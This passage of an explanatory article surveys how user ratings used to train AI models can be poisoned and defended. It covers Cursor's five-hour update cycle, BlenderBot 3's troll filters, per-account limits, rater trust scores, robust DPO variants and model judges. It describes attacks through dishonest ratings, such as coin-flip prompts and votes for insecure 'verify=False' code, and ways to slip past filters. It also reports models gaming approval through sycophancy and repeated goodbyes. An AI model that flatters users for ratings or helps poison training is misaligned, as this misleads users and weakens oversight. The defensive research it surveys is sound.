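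The argument also requires a reward that "truly captures what users want". Williams and colleagues' settings show two ways this can fail. Users may be unable to see the problem, as with the failed bookings, or they may want something that harms them, as in therapy talk. In both cases, users approve of the response instead of reporting a problem. Meta's users gave more hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye, and the researchers found the habit by reading its answers.

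Gaming is less of a risk in programming than in therapy because faulty code often fails within minutes. But programmers can also approve of code with faults they can't see. The insecure setting that Hilel and colleagues taught their models to use leaves a program working normally, so most users would keep it, and it would count as a success under Cursor's measure of lasting edits.

### What five hours leaves time to catch

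A short release cycle limits the damage from a bad update that people notice at once. Programmers usually react to a Composer edit within an hour, so Cursor can correct an obvious fault in the next version or the one after it. OpenAI began its GPT-4o rollback four days after it began the rollout, and Cursor could release 19 versions in that time.

Fast feedback corrects a model only if users dislike what it does. Williams and colleagues also trained each version on new reactions to the previous one, and the behaviour escalated because the simulated users liked it. A five-hour cycle could speed up that escalation as easily as it speeds up a correction.

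The main difficulty is harm that takes time to appear. If someone discovers a security hole after a week, the model has already had more than 30 updates in which it may have learned to repeat the mistake. Meta's A/B tests of its characters ran for seven days, far too long to run before each release when releases come every five hours. Cursor therefore relies on automatic tests, which can only detect problems that someone thought to measure. Han and colleagues also warn that delayed signals, such as whether a user returns, are much harder to predict from individual answers.

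Gradual changes can also go unnoticed if a company compares each version only with the previous one. If the share of answers with edits fell by 1% in each update, no single test would look alarming, but after 33 updates, or about a week, it would have fallen by 28%. Comparing every version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

Dishonest feedback also takes effect sooner. When a company trains on ratings every few months, it has time to inspect them and remove suspicious accounts. In a five-hour cycle, most of that work has to be automatic, and an attacker could see the same day whether a tactic had worked. Cursor's post doesn't mention any screening for dishonest customers. The billions of tokens in each batch would dilute one person's influence on common tasks, though perhaps not on tasks that use an obscure programming library. No one seems to have tested such an attack on this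 kind of system.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction. Engineers could then see which behaviour a trick exploits and reverse its effect on the reward. For Composer, they might weigh whether a programmer accepts an edit today against whether the programmer has to repair it next week.

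Cursor is also considering versions of Composer for particular organisations, trained on their own programmers' reactions. Dishonest feedback in one organisation would then affect only that organisation's model. But each model would learn from fewer people, so a few careless or dishonest programmers would have more influence over it.

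## Telling honest raters from hostile ones: BlenderBot 3 and later defences

Meta expected some hostile feedback when it opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in August 2022. Adults in the United States could talk to the bot on a website and rate each of its messages thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they could choose a reason from a menu, such as that the message was off topic, nonsensical or rude. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explained that Meta wanted to train later versions on this feedback, which would come from a mixture of "helpers" and "trolls".

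### Hostile conversations, mostly honest ratings

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that people had held about 228,000 conversations with the bot by mid-November. The researchers classed about 26% of conversations as adversarial, meaning that Meta's safety classifier, a model that flags offensive text, had flagged more than 5% of the messages. People who came through a small advertising campaign before the launch behaved much better than those who came after press coverage, so publicity seems to have made a difference.

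Users rated about 4% of the bot's messages, whereas Meta AI's users later gave hearts to only 0.1% of its messages. To check the ratings, the researchers had three paid crowdworkers judge each message in a sample and took the majority view.

| User's reaction to the message | Crowdworkers judged it good (ordinary conversations) | Crowdworkers judged it good (adversarial conversations) |
|---|---|---|
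| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38.8% | 35.6% |

People who insult a chatbot may still rate it honestly. Even in adversarial conversations, messages with a thumbs-up were better than unrated ones, and those with a thumbs-down were much worse.

The table also shows that sincere people often disagree. Crowdworkers approved of about half the messages that users had marked as nonsensical, so a filter that treats disagreement as a sign of hostility will throw out many honest ratings too.

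### Judging single ratings or whole users

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, a test for comparing such filters. Simulated users, half of them trolls, each submit about ten messages and label them safe or unsafe. A classifier learns from 200 of these messages, and the researchers count its mistakes on messages with correct labels. Because the researchers invented the trolls' labels, they knew which were false.

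Their filters all first split the data into several parts. A classifier trains on all parts but one, then predicts the labels in the remaining part. If its prediction differs from the user's label, that label is suspect. One filter removes each suspect label, another removes everything from users with too many suspect labels, and a third does both.

A fourth filter, PURR, gives each label $x$ a score:

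$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

$f(x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose two users give the same label, which the classifier considers 55% likely, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first user's other labels average 0.9 and the second's average 0.2, so the scores are 0.725 and 0.375. With a cutoff of 0.5, the filter keeps the first user's label and drops the second's.

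The table shows the classifier's error rate for two kinds of troll. Guessing would give 50%, and training on honest users alone gave 4%.

| Filter | Trolls who mislabel 80% of their messages | Trolls who submit only subtly unsafe messages and call them all safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspect labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
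| PURR | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record as well as each label clearly helps against ordinary trolls, though it also loses honest data. The filter that removed both users and labels found 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were not from trolls.

These filters did more harm than good against the trolls in the last column, which Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the data contained no similar messages with correct labels. The coin-flip attack from *LLM Hypnosis* has the same advantage, because if nobody else rates answers about wags, a classifier has no honest examples to show that the attacker's votes are wrong.

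PURR again did better than judging each message alone when tested on 527 messages that real people had written to BlenderBot 3. But the task was to find bad messages, not dishonest ratings, so the evidence that these filters catch dishonest raters comes from simulated raters.

### What filtering added to BlenderBot 3x

Meta then applied the idea to 94,428 real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Xu and colleagues removed users whose ratings too often contradicted the classifier's predictions and trained reward models to predict whether people would call a message good.

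| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, after removing suspect users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 crowdworker labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworker labels and filtered user ratings | 89.2% |

Filtering added only 1.3 points, presumably because most ratings were already sincere. Labels from paid crowdworkers worked much better even though there were only a quarter as many, but the comparison favours them because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test.

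Meta trained the new version, BlenderBot 3x, on labels from a reward model and an updated safety classifier rather than directly on the thumbs ratings. These models labelled the bot's past messages as good or bad, and training made the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. As a precaution, Meta discarded the good examples from users who had written unsafe messages. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's answers good, compared with 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's. Visitors to the site gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new version's messages, up from 2.12% for BlenderBot 3.

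In trials with a smaller model, training on the users' ratings alone brought no significant gain. Relabelling also protects against trolls, since a dishonest vote can influence the chatbot only through the reward model. The published results don't separate this protection from the effect of the filters.

### Limits on each account

A company can also limit each account's influence without deciding who is honest. If an attack needs $N$ ratings and training counts at most $m$ from each account, the attacker needs

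$$\text{accounts} = \lceil N/m \rceil$$

The basic attack in *LLM Hypnosis* used 200 dishonest ratings, so with a limit of five ratings per account the attacker would need 40 accounts. Hillel and colleagues found that the effect of their fake headlines became statistically significant at 100 ratings, which would take 20 accounts. The 5,000 ratings that got invented facts into some answers to open questions would take 1,000 accounts.

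These are small numbers for an organised group. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. The accounts had nothing to do with ratings, but five ratings from each would have made 120,000, which is 600 times as many as the basic attack needed.

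The limit works better against attacks on a model's general behaviour. In the earlier flattery example, attackers needed 750,000 ratings a day to outweigh indifferent honest users. Even if the limit of five ratings per account reset daily, they would need 150,000 accounts.

A limit on votes per account also makes hostile users harder to recognise. Ju and colleagues caught trolls because they misbehaved repeatedly, but an attacker with 40 accounts would give the filter only five votes from each. The company would have to link the accounts by other means, such as the IP addresses and request data that helped Anthropic trace the fraudulent accounts.

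A defender can more easily look for 200 copies of the same prompt, but the attacker can reword it. Hillel and colleagues tried variants that asked the model to pick a random bit or play a game instead of flipping a coin. Mixing the variants made no significant difference to the attack on multiple-choice questions and worked slightly better on open ones.

### Trust scores for raters

Another approach gives each rater a score and lets reliable people count for more. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate the scores from comparisons that several people have judged. Their method alternates between two steps:

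1. It estimates the probability that each answer is truly better (or that the two are tied), giving more weight to people who seem reliable.
2. It re-estimates each person's reliability from how often their votes match those estimates.

The steps repeat until the numbers settle. Comparisons on which reliable people agree then count for more in training. The weight is

$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big)$$

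where $s$ is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight rises. With equally reliable raters and $\lambda = 1$, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. Even an evenly split vote keeps a weight of 0.5, so this part of the method dampens disputed comparisons without removing them.

Paid annotators often judge the same pair of answers, but a chat user normally rates an answer that nobody else has seen. To compare raters, a company would have to show the same answers to several people, which raises privacy problems if the prompt came from a real conversation. An attacker could also build up a good record with honest votes. Suppose each account votes honestly nine times out of ten, and the company counts five randomly chosen votes from each. On average, only half a vote per account is then hostile, so the attacker needs 400 accounts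 instead of 40 to get 200 hostile votes counted. That is still under 2% of the number Anthropic found.

If the attacker's accounts are in the majority on a set of comparisons, the method may estimate the truth wrongly, and honest voters would then lose influence for disagreeing with the estimate.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring people without comparing them to other raters. The score measures whether they make the same choice when the question is repeated later or reworded, or when the answers are reordered. The reward model then gives less weight to inconsistent people. This should reduce the influence of careless ratings, but someone who always votes for the same falsehood is consistent and would score higher than an honest person with no firm opinion.

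### Training that resists flipped labels

Some researchers accept that dishonest votes will get through, so they change the training method instead. Two papers from autumn 2026 adapt DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of answers, to cope with reversed votes.

In the first, Yang and colleagues use a property described earlier, that in their simplified model the effect of reversing a vote doesn't depend on how far training has gone. They can therefore calculate in advance which reversals would do the most damage:

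$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i, y_w) - \psi(x_i, y_l) \rVert$$

The list $\psi$ describes an answer in numbers, so $s_i$ is large when the two answers are very different. Their method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

The researchers reversed 30% of 160,000 votes from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They then used KL divergence, where 0 means no difference, to measure how far each trained model was from one trained on the original votes. When the attacker reversed the most damaging votes, Trim-K cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Trimming helped much less when the attacker chose votes to steer the model towards a particular target. In that case, adding it to a penalty for moving away from the starting weights cut the distance from 0.130 to 0.118.

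Yang and colleagues call the 30% a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. With smaller attacks, losing honest data to trimming can do more harm than the attack, so the method seems poorly suited to 200 bad votes among 20,000. The company must also guess $K$. If the guess is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards more good data.

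An attacker could also choose pairs whose differences the score doesn't capture. Two programs that differ only in `verify=False` would probably have almost the same numerical description, so Trim-K would tend to keep the vote for the insecure one.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, instead let training decide which votes to distrust. Each vote gets a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the probability of seeing that vote becomes

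$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of that vote according to the current model. With $w = 1$, training treats the vote as in ordinary DPO. With $w = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the vote has no effect, and with $w = 0$, training treats it as a vote for the other answer. The method first trains with all weights at 1, then lowers the weights of votes that strongly contradict the resulting model, and repeats. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1.

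The quality of a language model's answers did not fall as researchers reversed more of its training votes, from 10% to 30%. The model even outperformed one trained with ordinary DPO on the original votes, perhaps because those votes already contained mistakes.

Luo and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any method with one vote per comparison. Suppose a vote is equally likely to be genuine or reversed, and we know exactly how people would honestly vote. The smallest possible error rate in telling the two apart is

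$$e = \frac{1}{1+\exp(|d|)}$$

where $d$ is the log-odds of the honest preference. If honest people prefer one answer 99 to 1, the error rate is 1%. At 3 to 1 it is 25%, and if they have no preference it is 50%, which is pure guessing. Catching every reversed vote among 10,000 requires honest preferences of roughly 10,000 to 1 or stronger on every pair. Where honest opinion is divided, as it often is about brands or politics, nobody can reliably pick out a dishonest vote from the vote alone.

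If a prankster casts all the votes on a subject, the first round of training teaches the model to agree with them, and the method then has no reason to lower their weights. If a few honest people had voted the other way, their votes would contradict the model, and the method might reverse them. Luo and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantees by assuming that the first round already points in the right direction.

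### Checking ratings with a model judge

A company could also have a strong language model judge whether each rating makes sense and discard those that fail this check. The judge would easily spot a coin-flip prompt, but an attacker can pick claims that are hard to check, such as a fake headline about an event after the judge's training data ends. Web search would help, at extra cost for every rating. Even when nobody is attacking, the judge can reject honest ratings that point to faults it cannot detect.

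Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied this weakness with written complaints. They had a model insert four kinds of fault into answers to 500 difficult questions. In one example, a database command meant to delete only inactive accounts lost its condition, so it would delete every account. They also collected 1,000 real conversations in which users complained about an answer.

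Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the fault and the other did not, so a good judge should have preferred the fixed answer every time.

| Reviser and data | Fault fixed with the complaint | Fault fixed without it | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
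|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted faults | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted faults | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 53% | 26% | 54% |

In the remaining cases, the judge preferred the faulty answer or declared a tie. Its mistakes seem to come partly from blind spots it shares with the model revising the answer. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time on faults it could fix unaided, but only 72.2% of the time on faults it could fix only with the complaint. The judge also tended to reward better style over corrected substance.

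It was much more reliable when the two answers were identical except for one planted fault, choosing the original over the faulty copy at least 96% of the time. The failures appeared when the answers also differed in wording, length and emphasis, as they usually do in a side-by-side comparison.

The results for real complaints are less certain because a model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with a human annotator was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults. The study also used written complaints instead of thumbs ratings. Its closest equivalent to a thumbs-down was a message that the answer was wrong, with no further detail. Even this raised the share of planted faults that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 86.3% to 89.7%, and Qwen's share from 49.2% to 59.5%.

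Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test a filter. But if a judge checking ratings made similar mistakes, a company that kept only the ratings the judge agreed with would lose many of the most useful ones, which reveal faults its own models don't detect. The company could instead send disputed ratings to paid annotators, which costs more but keeps that information.

### What companies disclose, and whether anyone has attacked

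Meta's openness about BlenderBot 3 is still unusual. The company described its filters and released the conversations and about 154,000 pieces of feedback to other researchers.

Other companies have said much less. The privacy policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic explain how they store and use ratings, but not how they detect dishonest ones. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI made changes such as testing for sycophancy before a launch. These could catch some harmful results of bad feedback, whoever gave it, but would not identify a hostile rater. Chatbot Arena has described its login and bot checks, but it ranks other companies' models.

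Companies may have defences they don't publish. Some secrecy is justified, because an attacker who knows that the limit is five ratings per account will stay within it.

No public report seems to document a hostile campaign that changed a commercial assistant through its rating buttons. The closest cases differ in important ways:

- **Tay:** In 2016, users got this Microsoft chatbot to post racist messages on Twitter, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. They did so by talking to it, not by rating its answers.
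- **BlenderBot 3:** The bot had many hostile users, but it was a research project, and most of their ratings appear to have been genuine.
- **GPT-4o:** User ratings helped to make the April 2025 update sycophantic, but there is no sign that those users intended it.

The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Attackers cannot see whether a company used their ratings, and the public would not notice a failed attempt. A successful attack might affect only answers on an obscure subject, and users could easily mistake those answers for ordinary errors. The company is best placed to find such an attack, but it would have to search its own data and has little commercial reason to announce what it finds.
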